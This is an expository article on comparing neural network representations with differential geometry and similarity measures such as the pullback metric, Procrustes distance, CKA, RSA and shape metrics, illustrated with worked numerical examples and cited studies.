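# Comparing neural network representations with differential geometry

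## Activations as points on a manifold

A neural network processes an input in layers of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, so a layer of 512 units maps each photograph to a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers compare these vectors across networks to find out whether networks that solve the same task have learned the same features. They cannot compare the vectors entry by entry, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties unit 7 of one network to unit 7 of another. The two layers may also have different numbers of units. Geometric methods instead compare quantities that stay the same under a change of coordinates, such as the distances between activation vectors or the lengths and angles along the surface on which the vectors lie.

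Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, illustrates the difficulty using five autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild their input from an intermediate code. Each was trained independently on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Maiorca projected the codes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which they spread most. When each network had its own projection, the five pictures looked nearly alike, with the digit clusters in the same arrangement. When Maiorca fitted the projection to one network and applied it to the others, their pictures lost that arrangement. Such a projection keeps only the directions of greatest spread, so the similar pictures show that the codes share a coarse layout, but not whether their finer structure matches.

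### Which differences to ignore

A layer's representation is the map φ from inputs to the layer's activation vectors. Stacking the vectors for n inputs gives the activation matrix X, which has one row per input and one column per unit, so the number of columns is the layer's width d. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) uses "representation" for the matrix instead. It is useful to distinguish the two because the map has derivatives, whereas the matrix records only a finite sample.

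Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the obvious comparison, subtracting one activation matrix from the other, fails even for two copies of one network whose units are in a different order. A layer with two units and three inputs, A, B and C, is enough to show why, as well as the effects of other changes.

| Change to the layer | A | B | C | Distance A–B | Distance A–C | Distance B–C |
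|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap the two units | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Rotate by about 37° | (1.6, 1.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift by (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 2.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 3 | (6, 0) | (0, 3) | (6, 3) | 6.71 | 3 | 6 |
| Halve unit 1, double unit 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |

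Swapping the units is a permutation. It preserves every distance and angle between activation vectors, even though the difference between the original and swapped matrices has size √12, about 3.5. A rotation also preserves distances and angles, but it mixes the units, so unit 1, which did not respond to B before the rotation, now responds to every input, as does unit 2. Rotations and reflections together make up the orthogonal transformations, which include permutations.

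A shift preserves distances but changes angles measured from the origin (the angle between A and B drops from 90° to 45°). Many measures remove shifts beforehand by subtracting each column's mean. Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor, so it preserves their ratios and the angles. The last row of the table shows a general invertible linear map, which does change the geometry. C was closer to A than to B, and now it is closer to B. The map still preserves linear structure, such as C being the sum of A and B.

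Klabunde and colleagues recount a disagreement about how much of this a comparison should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map, since the next linear layer could undo it and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such maps, and that ignoring them makes all full-rank activation matrices equivalent when a layer has more units than the sample has inputs. The problem already arises in the two-unit layer if the sample holds only A and B, because some invertible linear map would carry their two vectors to any other two that do not lie on one line through the origin. Kornblith and colleagues preferred to ignore only orthogonal transformations, but even that can be too permissive. Klabunde and colleagues note that if one axis of a word embedding runs from "dark" to "bright", a rotation destroys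 something that the comparison ought to register.

### The manifold hypothesis

Geometry can come from the distances between sampled points or from the surface the points are sampled from. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as a circle looks like a line and the surface of a sphere looks like a plane. Its dimension, m, is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position near any of its points. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable may have tens of thousands of pixel values each, but only the cup's angle varies, so they lie on a one-dimensional closed curve in pixel space.

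The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to data in general. It is the claim that "data tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold" (*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2013). A network maps the manifold of inputs into activation space. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) states that, under weak conditions, the activations for all possible inputs form a manifold with the same topology, so it has the same number of connected pieces and the same holes. A layer that maps different inputs to the same vector can violate those conditions.

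The manifold hypothesis is still debated for natural data. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, discuss evidence that common image datasets are better described as a union of separate manifolds, one for each class, possibly with different dimensions. They also show that the usual estimators, which rely on distances to nearest neighbours, do not measure the manifold's dimension inside a network. Almost all standard layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and a map with that property cannot raise the manifold's dimension. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of many networks. The geometry that follows is therefore best justified in experiments where the researcher builds the inputs from one or two known variables.

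### Tangent vectors, the Jacobian and the pullback metric

Let x₁, …, xₘ be coordinates on the input manifold, and let p be a point on it. A tangent vector v at p is the velocity of some path along the manifold through p. For the cup, v is a rate of turning. The Jacobian J of the representation φ at p is the d × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of unit i's activation with respect to xⱼ. It gives the best linear approximation to φ near p. For small ε, φ(p + εv) equals φ(p) + εJv up to an error of order ε². So when the input moves with velocity v, the activation vector moves with velocity Jv.

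A Riemannian metric gives each point of a manifold an inner product between tangent vectors, and this inner product varies smoothly from point to point. In coordinates, it is a symmetric matrix g with positive eigenvalues. The squared length of a tangent vector v is vᵀgv, and the cosine of the angle between v and w is vᵀgw divided by the product of their lengths. Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* that the metric is useful because g depends on position, so the same displacement can be long in one place and short in another.

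Any smooth representation induces an inner product of this kind on its inputs. Take two tangent vectors v and w, push them forward to Jv and Jw, and form the ordinary dot product in activation space. Since (Jv)·(Jw) = vᵀJᵀJw, the matrix of the induced inner product is

G = JᵀJ.

This is the pullback metric. It is an m × m matrix whatever the width of the layer, so layers with 512 and 2,048 units yield matrices of the same size at each input. Brandon and colleagues interpret the entries in terms of the task. A diagonal entry is the squared speed at which the activations change with one variable. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of the changes that two variables cause, which is zero when those changes are perpendicular.

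The map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂/2) squashes a plane to half its height. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, ½), and G has rows (1, 0) and (0, ¼). The tangent vector (1, 0) keeps its length of 1, but (0, 1) has length √¼ = ½ under G, so this layer is half as sensitive to the second variable as to the first. The map also changes angles. The diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) were perpendicular, but under G their inner product is 1 − ¼ = ¾ and each has squared length 5⁄4, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6 and the angle is about 53°.

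Only some of the changes in the table above affect the pullback metric G = JᵀJ. Rotating, reflecting or permuting the units replaces J with QJ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ and G stays the same. Shifting all activations by a constant vector doesn't change J, so it doesn't change G either. Multiplying all activations by 3 multiplies G by 9, and applying a general linear map A turns G into JᵀAᵀAJ, which is usually a different matrix. The entries of G also depend on the coordinates chosen for the input manifold, but the lengths and angles they encode do not.

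For the squashing map, G is the same everywhere because the map is linear. In a trained network G varies, and the variation can be informative. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) describes a network with three hidden units, trained on points of a circle labelled 1 on one half and −1 on the other. The input manifold has a single coordinate, the angle θ, so G is a single number, the squared speed of the hidden activations as θ changes. After training, G was large around the two angles where the label flips, which means the network had stretched the circle there. The untrained network did not show this effect.

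G is not always a Riemannian metric in the strict sense. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 0) gives a G with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so movement along x₂ has zero length. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) notes that this degeneracy always occurs when a map goes to a space of lower dimension. Bond and colleagues encounter an extreme case when they apply the same formula to the later part of a network, which maps an intermediate layer with about 200,000 activations to a camera position described by nine numbers. At most nine independent directions in that layer can have nonzero length. Changes along the others do not affect the camera position, at least to first order.

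### Geodesic distance and isometry

The length of a path is the integral of √(vᵀGv) over time, where v is the velocity at each moment. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path that joins them without leaving the manifold. A geodesic is a path that is shortest between any two nearby points on it, like a great circle on a globe. Under the squashing map, the geodesic distance from (0, 0) to (0, 4) is 2. When G varies, the shortest path generally bends towards regions where G assigns shorter lengths to steps, and finding it requires solving a differential equation. Bond and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical at 200,000 dimensions and use an approximation.

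An isometry between two manifolds is a smooth map, with a smooth inverse, that preserves the lengths of curves. *An Extended Cencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (2012) states this condition as a requirement that the pullback of the second manifold's Riemannian metric through the map equal the first manifold's metric. An isometry therefore also preserves geodesic distances. In activation space with straight-line distances, the isometries are rotations, reflections, translations and their combinations.

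### A flat sheet and a rolled one

Lay a sheet of paper on a table, then roll it into a tube whose edges almost meet. Rolling bends the paper without stretching it. An ant walking across the sheet would cover the same distance as before, and any two lines drawn on it would cross at the same angle. These lengths and angles within the surface make up its intrinsic geometry, which the pullback metric records in full. But opposite edges of the sheet, once far apart, are now close together through the air. Straight-line distances of this sort belong to the extrinsic geometry, the way the manifold sits in the surrounding space. In numbers, a sheet 6 units wide on a tube of radius 1 has edges that are still 6 apart along the paper but only about 0.28 apart in a straight line. (Maiorca uses "extrinsic" more loosely, for coordinate values and the orientation of axes. Those change under a rotation,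 and straight-line distances do not.)

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, use the flat and the rolled sheet to argue that intrinsic geometry reveals more about a network's computation, because it reflects how the network has warped its inputs. But the extrinsic arrangement matters for the next layer, which begins by taking weighted sums of activations. A single flat cut can separate the left half of a flat sheet from the right half, but no flat cut can do so once the sheet is wound into a spiral of many turns, even though its intrinsic geometry is the same.

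Finite samples are also a problem for intrinsic geometry. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, proved that any finite set of points with given distances can be placed on some smooth closed surface so that the geodesic distances exceed the given ones by an arbitrarily small proportion. The surface may need many handles and sharp bends. An exact fit can be impossible. Suppose three points each lie at distance 1 from a centre and at distance 2 from one another. The shortest path between any two of them would run straight through the centre, so their three directions from the centre would all have to be opposite to one another, which is impossible. Any finite table of geodesic distances is therefore consistent, up to an arbitrarily small error, with the hypothesis that the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold. Further limits on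 the manifold make the hypothesis more restrictive, so *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* bounds the manifold's volume and its reach, which controls how sharply it can bend and how close it can come to touching itself.

### Networks as points

Researchers also use geometry to study a space in which each point is an entire representation, and this space is easy to confuse with the activation manifold. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the distance between two inputs within one layer from the distance between two layers, taking all inputs into account, and uses this space to measure the latter. The layers of one network trace a path through the space from the raw pixels towards the correct labels, and the paper also computes geodesics there. Each point on such a geodesic is a full table of similarities among the inputs,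 whereas each point on a geodesic of the activation manifold is one activation vector.

Williams and colleagues build spaces of this kind to study large collections of networks. They require the distance between two networks to be symmetric, to be zero exactly when an allowed transformation turns one activation matrix into the other, and to obey the triangle inequality, so that two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. Many authors call such a distance a metric, which is easy to confuse with the Riemannian metric, an inner product at each point of a manifold.

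Before most of these measures existed, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether networks that perform equally well have learned the same features or radically different ones. They trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then paired the units of two networks by how strongly their activations correlated over the validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so only some features had a near-perfect counterpart in the other network.

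A unit in one network may have no counterpart in another even when both networks represent the same feature. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to cover the varieties of human face while another uses five, so a one-to-one pairing would leave a unit over. More generally, they found groups of units that spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, although the individual units differed. Whether such networks have learned "the same" features depends on which transformations the comparison ignores. If it ignores only the order of the units, the four networks match in part. If it also ignores rotations within a subspace, they match in more respects, and a comparison that ignores every invertible linear map can match any two layers, given few enough inputs.

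## Procrustes, CKA and shape metrics

Two trained layers rarely match exactly even after a rotation, so a comparison that ignores rotation has to measure how far apart they remain. The Procrustes distance is the distance between two activation matrices after one has been rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the dot products between activation vectors within each layer, which rotation does not change.

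### Finding the best rotation

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs. Subtract the mean from each column, and suppose for now that both layers have width d. The size of a matrix, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The Procrustes distance is

P(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I.

Expanding the square gives

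‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible. The matrix XᵀY has one entry for each pair of units, one unit from each layer, and the entry measures how strongly the two vary together across the inputs.

Williams and colleagues give the solution, which Schönemann found in 1966. It uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Here XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with non-negative entries σ₁, σ₂, … called singular values. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(SZ) with Z = VᵀQU, and this equals the sum of the terms σᵢzᵢᵢ. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is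 orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1. Then Z is the identity matrix and Q = VUᵀ. The maximum is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, known as its nuclear norm and written ‖XᵀY‖∗, so

P² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

This distance grows with the scale of the activations. Dividing the nuclear norm by the product of the two matrices' Frobenius norms removes this dependence. The result, ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖‖Y‖), lies between 0 and 1 and is the cosine of the angle between the two layers after the best alignment.

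The earlier table includes a layer with two units and three inputs. Swapping its units, or rotating or shifting its activations, gives a Procrustes distance of 0 from the original. Tripling the activations gives a distance of 3.65, but the cosine stays at 1. Halving unit 1 and doubling unit 2 gives a distance of 0.99 and a cosine of 0.85, because no rotation can undo that change.

### Comparing tables of similarities

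Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. These are n × n matrices, with one row and one column per input, and the entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the first layer's activation vectors for inputs i and j. Rotating the layer replaces X with XQ and K with XQQᵀXᵀ, which is K again. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing layers by the cosine of the angle between K and L, treating each matrix as a vector with n² entries. This is linear CKA:

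CKA = tr(KL) / (‖K‖‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖‖YᵀY‖).

The two forms agree because tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖². So the similarity between two tables of inputs is also a sum over pairs of units. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, ignores uniform scaling and works for layers of different widths. (Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian kernel in place of the dot product and got similar results in most experiments.)

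Neuroscientists had been comparing such tables for longer, under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes RSA as summarising a brain region by a representational dissimilarity matrix, whose entries measure how different the activity patterns for two stimuli are. If the entries are squared straight-line distances, they can be computed from K, since the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. RSA traditionally compares two of these matrices by Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries.

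### Halving one column

CKA and the Procrustes cosine both depend on the singular values of XᵀY, but CKA adds up their squares and the Procrustes cosine adds up the values themselves. To see the effect, let X have two uncorrelated columns of variance 1, and let Y be X with the second column halved. After division by n, XᵀX is the identity matrix, XᵀY has diagonal entries 1 and ½, and YᵀY has diagonal entries 1 and ¼. Then

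CKA = (1 + ¼) / (√2 × √(1 + 1⁄16)) ≈ 0.857,

Procrustes cosine = (1 + ½) / (√2 × √(1 + ¼)) ≈ 0.949.

A CKA of 0.86 and a Procrustes cosine of 0.95 correspond to angles of 31° and 18°. Both scores describe the same pair of layers, so if one study reports a CKA of 0.86 and another reports a Procrustes cosine of 0.95, the networks in the second study are not necessarily more alike.

The squares also make CKA give more weight to directions of high variance. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances of the first layer's i-th principal component and the second layer's j-th, and let cᵢⱼ be the correlation between those components across inputs. The numerator of CKA is then proportional to the sum of λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² over all pairs, so each squared correlation is weighted by a product of variances. When the components of the two layers pair off one to one, the Procrustes cosine weights each pair's correlation by the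 product of their standard deviations. If a component has a tenth of the leading component's standard deviation in both layers, its weight relative to the leading component is 1/100 in the Procrustes cosine and 1/10,000 in CKA.

This can hide large differences. Suppose two layers share one component of variance 100, and each also has 100 components of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with everything in the other layer. Half of each layer's variance has no counterpart in the other. The Procrustes cosine is 100/200 = 0.5, but CKA is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99.

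Kornblith and colleagues consider sensitivity to variance an advantage. They found that networks trained from different random weights had similar large principal components, and distances between inputs depend mainly on those components. In linear models, gradient descent also learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. A measure invariant to all invertible linear maps would give the same score to two networks that matched only in their large components as to two that matched only in their small ones. These are good reasons to let variance count, but it's still unclear whether it should count as heavily as it does in CKA.

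### Shapes and true distances

In statistical shape analysis, the shape of a set of landmark points is what remains after removing their position, orientation and size. Williams and colleagues apply this idea to networks by treating the inputs as landmarks, and generalise it by letting the researcher choose which transformations to ignore. Two activation matrices X and Y have the same shape if an allowed transformation T turns one into the other, and the distance between their shapes is the smallest ‖X − YT‖ over all allowed T. They call these distances generalised shape metrics.

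The allowed transformations must meet two conditions. They must form a group, so that undoing one, or applying one after another, is also allowed. And each must be an isometry, which for linear maps means a rotation or reflection. These conditions yield the triangle inequality. Let A be the transformation that best aligns Z with X, and B the one that best aligns Y with Z. Applying B and then A to Y is allowed, though it may not be the best way to align Y with X, so

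d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YBA‖ ≤ ‖X − ZA‖ + ‖ZA − YBA‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The last step holds because A is an isometry, so it preserves the distance between Z and YB. The argument would fail for a general linear map, which could shrink that distance.

Allowing every rotation and reflection gives the Procrustes distance, and allowing only permutations gives a stricter distance that pairs the units one to one. To ignore all invertible linear maps, researchers can first whiten each layer, transforming it so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated, and then find the best rotation. This amounts to canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units in the two layers that correlate most strongly. Partial whitening gives a range of distances between CCA and Procrustes.

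Williams and colleagues also designed a distance for convolutional layers, whose output is a grid of positions with several channels at each. Flattening the grid into one vector lets a rotation mix positions, so a layer whose positions have been scrambled counts as equivalent to the original. Their distance rotates only the channels. On a toy dataset of stacked handwritten digits, it separated scrambled images from coherent ones, which the flattened comparison could not do.

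Many methods for analysing collections of networks rely on the triangle inequality. Clustering, for example, may put networks A and C in one group only because both are close to B. Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a property of one network from the networks closest to it, also have guarantees that depend on the inequality. One minus CKA does not obey it. Take three layers with two uncorrelated columns each, and let the variances of the columns be 1 and 0 in the first layer, 0.87 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.5 and 0.87 in the third. CKA is 0.87 for each pair of neighbouring layers and 0.5 for the first and third. One minus CKA is therefore 0.13 for each neighbouring pair but 0.5 for the first and third layers, almost twice the sum of the other two distances. The angles whose cosines are these CKA values are 30°, 30° and 60°, which satisfy the inequality.

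Williams and colleagues checked how often violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice when dissimilarity is measured as one minus the Procrustes cosine. They first used Allen Brain Observatory recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain during 1,600 frames of a film. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 violated the inequality with at least one other region. RSA with rank correlation produced violations for 14 pairs. They also analysed 2,000 networks from NAS-Bench-101, a catalogue of 423,624 designs for image-classifying networks. In the first layer, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of networks had a violation. Replacing the cosine measure with the angle removes the violations. It also changed the hierarchical clustering of the brain regions, with the two cluster trees about 85% similar.

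They then placed each network or brain region at a point in Euclidean space, so that the straight-line distances between points approximated the shape distances. About 20 dimensions were enough to approximate them well. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the brain data and 10% for NAS-Bench-101, whereas the two-dimensional maps common in earlier work distorted them badly. The coordinates can also be used as inputs to ordinary regression, which predicted a mouse brain region's place in the anatomical hierarchy. Different layers of the same cortical region lay close together.

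For NAS-Bench-101, the coordinates predicted a network's accuracy on test images moderately well, even when they came from early layers. This is surprising for the first layer, which has the same design in every network. Williams and colleagues attribute the first layer's differences to training, because the later layers differ and send back different gradients. Networks that were close in one layer also tended to be close in the others. Shape distances between networks are therefore related to their performance, but this correlation does not show that networks with similar shapes compute their answers in the same way.

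### Layers as a path on a sphere

The arccosine of CKA does satisfy the triangle inequality, and it is a distance on a sphere. Dividing K and L by their sizes turns each into a vector of length 1 with n² entries, so both lie on a sphere of radius 1. CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, and the angle in radians is the length of the shortest arc on the sphere that joins them. In the example with the halved column, the angle is 31°.

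In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) used this distance to measure the path that a network's layers trace from pixels to labels. They trained two families of image classifiers, ResNets and VGG networks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the depth and width, used five random seeds for each network, and computed each path from 1,000 test images. When they projected the paths onto the two directions of greatest spread, networks of different designs followed nearly the same path. Networks trained on another collection, TinyImageNet, began along a similar path and then branched off, so the shared path does not come from the architecture alone.

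Training lengthened the steps between successive layers. Larger weights alone cannot explain this, because the distance does not depend on scale. Deeper networks had shorter steps on average, although even the deepest had a few about as long as any in the shallow networks.

Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the paths. In a straight path, the angle at each layer between the incoming and outgoing steps is 180°. They found angles concentrated just above 90°, so the paths turned sharply at nearly every layer, and in shallow, wide networks training made the turns sharper. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, but that does not explain why training made the turns sharper.

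The paths also strayed far from the shortest route between pixels and labels, whether distance was measured by the arccosine of CKA or by the angle from the Procrustes cosine. One possible reason is that neither angle reflects how hard it is for a network to turn one set of activations into another. Networks may also be inefficient, or their architecture may rule out the shortest route. Lange and colleagues argue that the architecture must account for part of the detour, because the space of similarity tables generally has more dimensions than a layer has parameters. Wider networks, which have more freedom at each step, did deviate less. The paths therefore describe real differences between networks, but their length does not yet measure how much computation a network does.

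### Aligning units and comparing inputs

Procrustes analysis looks for a rotation between units, and CKA and RSA compare tables of inputs without looking for one. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, showed that the two approaches can give exactly the same number. The Procrustes distance between X and Y equals the Bures distance between K and L, which is known from quantum information theory and has the formula

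B² = tr K + tr L − 2 tr((K^½ L K^½)^½),

where K^½ is the matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is K. The first two terms are ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖². The last trace is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of K^½LK^½. That matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as YᵀKY, which equals (XᵀY)ᵀ(XᵀY), and their square roots are the singular values of XᵀY. So the trace is the nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖∗, and B² is the same as P².

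The Bures distance needs no rotation, so it applies directly to layers of different widths and still obeys the triangle inequality. Earlier work had padded the narrower layer with zeros. The Bures distance also equals the 2-Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory, between two Gaussian distributions that have the same mean and covariance matrices K and L.

The Procrustes cosine and CKA both depend only on K and L, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2024) found that they can differ by a factor of two or three. They also proved that the square of the Procrustes cosine is at least CKA/√(rs) and at most CKA times the smaller of r and s. Here r and s are the ranks of K and L, the numbers of independent directions in which the two layers vary. The bounds are tight for rank 1 but loose for wide layers. If both ranks are 100 and CKA is 0.9, the bounds allow any Procrustes cosine from 0.09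 to 1.

### Distances between positive definite matrices

The arccosine of CKA treats K and L as arbitrary vectors. But a table of dot products can't have negative eigenvalues, and if all its eigenvalues are positive it belongs to the space of positive definite matrices, which has a curved geometry of its own. Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues (2020), in *Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations*, measure distance within that space. At each matrix K they use the Riemannian metric that assigns to two directions of change, W₁ and W₂, the inner product tr(K⁻¹W₁K⁻¹W₂). The length of the shortest path from K to L is then

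√(Σ log² σᵢ), where the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of K⁻¹L.

For 1 × 1 matrices a and b the formula reduces to |log b − log a|, so 1 is as far from 2 as 100 is from 200. The choice of geometry can change which of two matrices is closer to a third. In a 2 × 2 example from Shahbazi and colleagues, the straight-line distances from one matrix to two others are 0.4 and 0.3, but the distances along the curved space are 0.75 and 1.40.

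When K and L have the same eigenvectors, the distance depends only on the ratios of their eigenvalues. Halving a column therefore gives a distance of log 4, about 1.39, whether that column has the largest variance in the layer or the smallest. Halving the column with the smallest variance would barely change CKA.

In tests based on brain scans, Shahbazi and colleagues' distance recognised related activity patterns from fewer measurement points than the other measures, with CKA second, even though its sensitivity to directions with little variance could have made it pick up mostly noise. They also trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and measured how often a layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. With ten images as inputs, one from each class, their distance identified the right layer significantly more often than CKA.

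This distance requires K to have an inverse, which takes at least as many units as inputs, so the small number of images suits it. The halved-column example fails the requirement for any sample of more than two inputs. Lange and colleagues decided against the distance because matrices without full rank are infinitely far from the others, and the table of correct labels never has full rank when two images belong to the same class. *Riemannian Distances*, part of the documentation for the software library rsatoolbox, describes a version that first fits a mixture of the similarity matrix and a noise matrix, which takes more computation. The distance is therefore most useful for small sets of inputs and wide layers, as in many neuroscience experiments.

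### What a linear decoder can read out

The next layer works with weighted sums of activations, so a natural test of similarity is whether the same sums are available from both layers. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that CKA can be derived from this test.

Let z be a list of target values, one for each input, and let a decoder with weights w predict them as Xw. Choose w to maximise

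(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2) wᵀw,

which rewards agreement with the target and penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(bn), so the prediction Xw is proportional to Kz. The best decoder for the other layer likewise gives a prediction proportional to Lz, and the dot product of the two predictions is proportional to zᵀKLz. Now average over random targets whose values at different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average is proportional to tr(KL), the numerator of CKA, and normalising it gives CKA itself. So CKA measures how well the best decoders of the two layers agree, on average over such targets, when large weights are costly.

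The penalty explains the preference for high variance. In the halved-column example, a target equal to the first column gives the same prediction from both layers. For a target equal to the second column, the prediction from Y is a quarter as large as that from X, because recovering the target at full size from the halved column would take large weights. Penalising the size of the prediction instead of the weights removes this effect, and the same derivation then gives the average squared correlation from CCA. A mixture of both penalties corresponds to ridge regression and gives a distance called GULP.

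The average covers every way of assigning values to the inputs, including assignments that give unrelated values to two nearly identical photographs, which few real tasks do. A high average also doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular task. In the earlier example of two layers that share one strong component, CKA is 0.99. But if the target is one of the first layer's 100 unshared components, a linear decoder can recover it perfectly from that layer and not at all from the other. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could instead compare decoders for a fixed target.

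They also proved bounds that connect decoding with the Procrustes distance. Scale both layers so that K and L have trace 1, and let D be the average squared difference between the two predictions. Then

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is the participation ratio of K − L, roughly the number of directions over which the difference between the tables is spread. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the decoders nearly agree on average. The converse holds only if R is small. For the two layers with one shared component, P is 1, against a maximum of √2, but the difference is spread over 200 directions and D is only 0.005, the lowest value the bounds allow. The Procrustes distance is thus the stricter test, and two layers can fail it by a wide margin while their decoders agree closely on average.

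How much we can learn about a network's function from either score depends on how well linear decoding approximates what the rest of the network does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) drops geometry and defines two layers as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Halving a column doesn't affect this similarity, because doubling recovers the original value. The same is true of any invertible map, however much it bends or stretches the activations, so the definition ignores how easily a later layer could use the information.

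## Comparing networks by how they stretch the input manifold

Procrustes distance and CKA compare finite sets of activation vectors. The pullback metric, G = JᵀJ, instead describes how a layer stretches the input manifold around each input. In 2017, Hauser and Ray, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*, treated a feedforward network as a series of coordinate changes on the data manifold. Hauser and Ray also derived a closed formula for G that works backwards through the layers, as backpropagation does. For three layers with Jacobians J₁, J₂ and J₃, the chain rule gives J = J₃J₂J₁, and so

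G = J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀJ₃ᵀJ₃J₂J₁.

The calculation starts with the ordinary dot product in the last layer and works back to the input, multiplying by each layer's Jacobian on both sides. The original experiments were small. Later studies trained networks on manifolds built from one or two known variables and looked at where G became large.

### Stretching around class boundaries

The circle network of Pellegrino and Chadwick, described earlier, stretched its inputs where the label flips. Brandon and colleagues extended this kind of task to two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, which together trace out a torus. The network receives the cosine and sine of each angle. The sign of each sine gives a true-or-false value, and the network has to compute a logical function of the two values, such as AND or XOR (true when exactly one of them is true).

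For a linear network learning AND, Brandon and colleagues derived how G changes during training. With a wide hidden layer, G starts close to the identity matrix everywhere. Training then adds a growing multiple of the matrix with rows (cos²θ₁, cos θ₁ cos θ₂) and (cos θ₁ cos θ₂, cos²θ₂). Its diagonal entries peak at angles 0 and π, where the labels flip, because the network learns to respond to sin θ₁ + sin θ₂ and a sine changes fastest where it crosses zero. The matrix has determinant zero because the learned part of the activations does not change when the two angles vary while sin θ₁ + sin θ₂ stays constant.

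Unlike a linear layer, a nonlinear layer can sharpen the sine further. Brandon and colleagues trained a network with four hidden tanh units on XOR and found that G was large near the class boundaries and small elsewhere, so the hidden layer had turned each angle into something close to a binary value. They also compared the hidden layer with the output, using AND and OR on both a torus and a plane. The hidden layer stretched the inputs near the boundary of each variable, while the output stretched them only where the answer changes. In the AND task, for example, the hidden layer stretches the torus where θ₁ crosses its boundary while θ₂ is in its false half, but the output does not, because the answer stays false.

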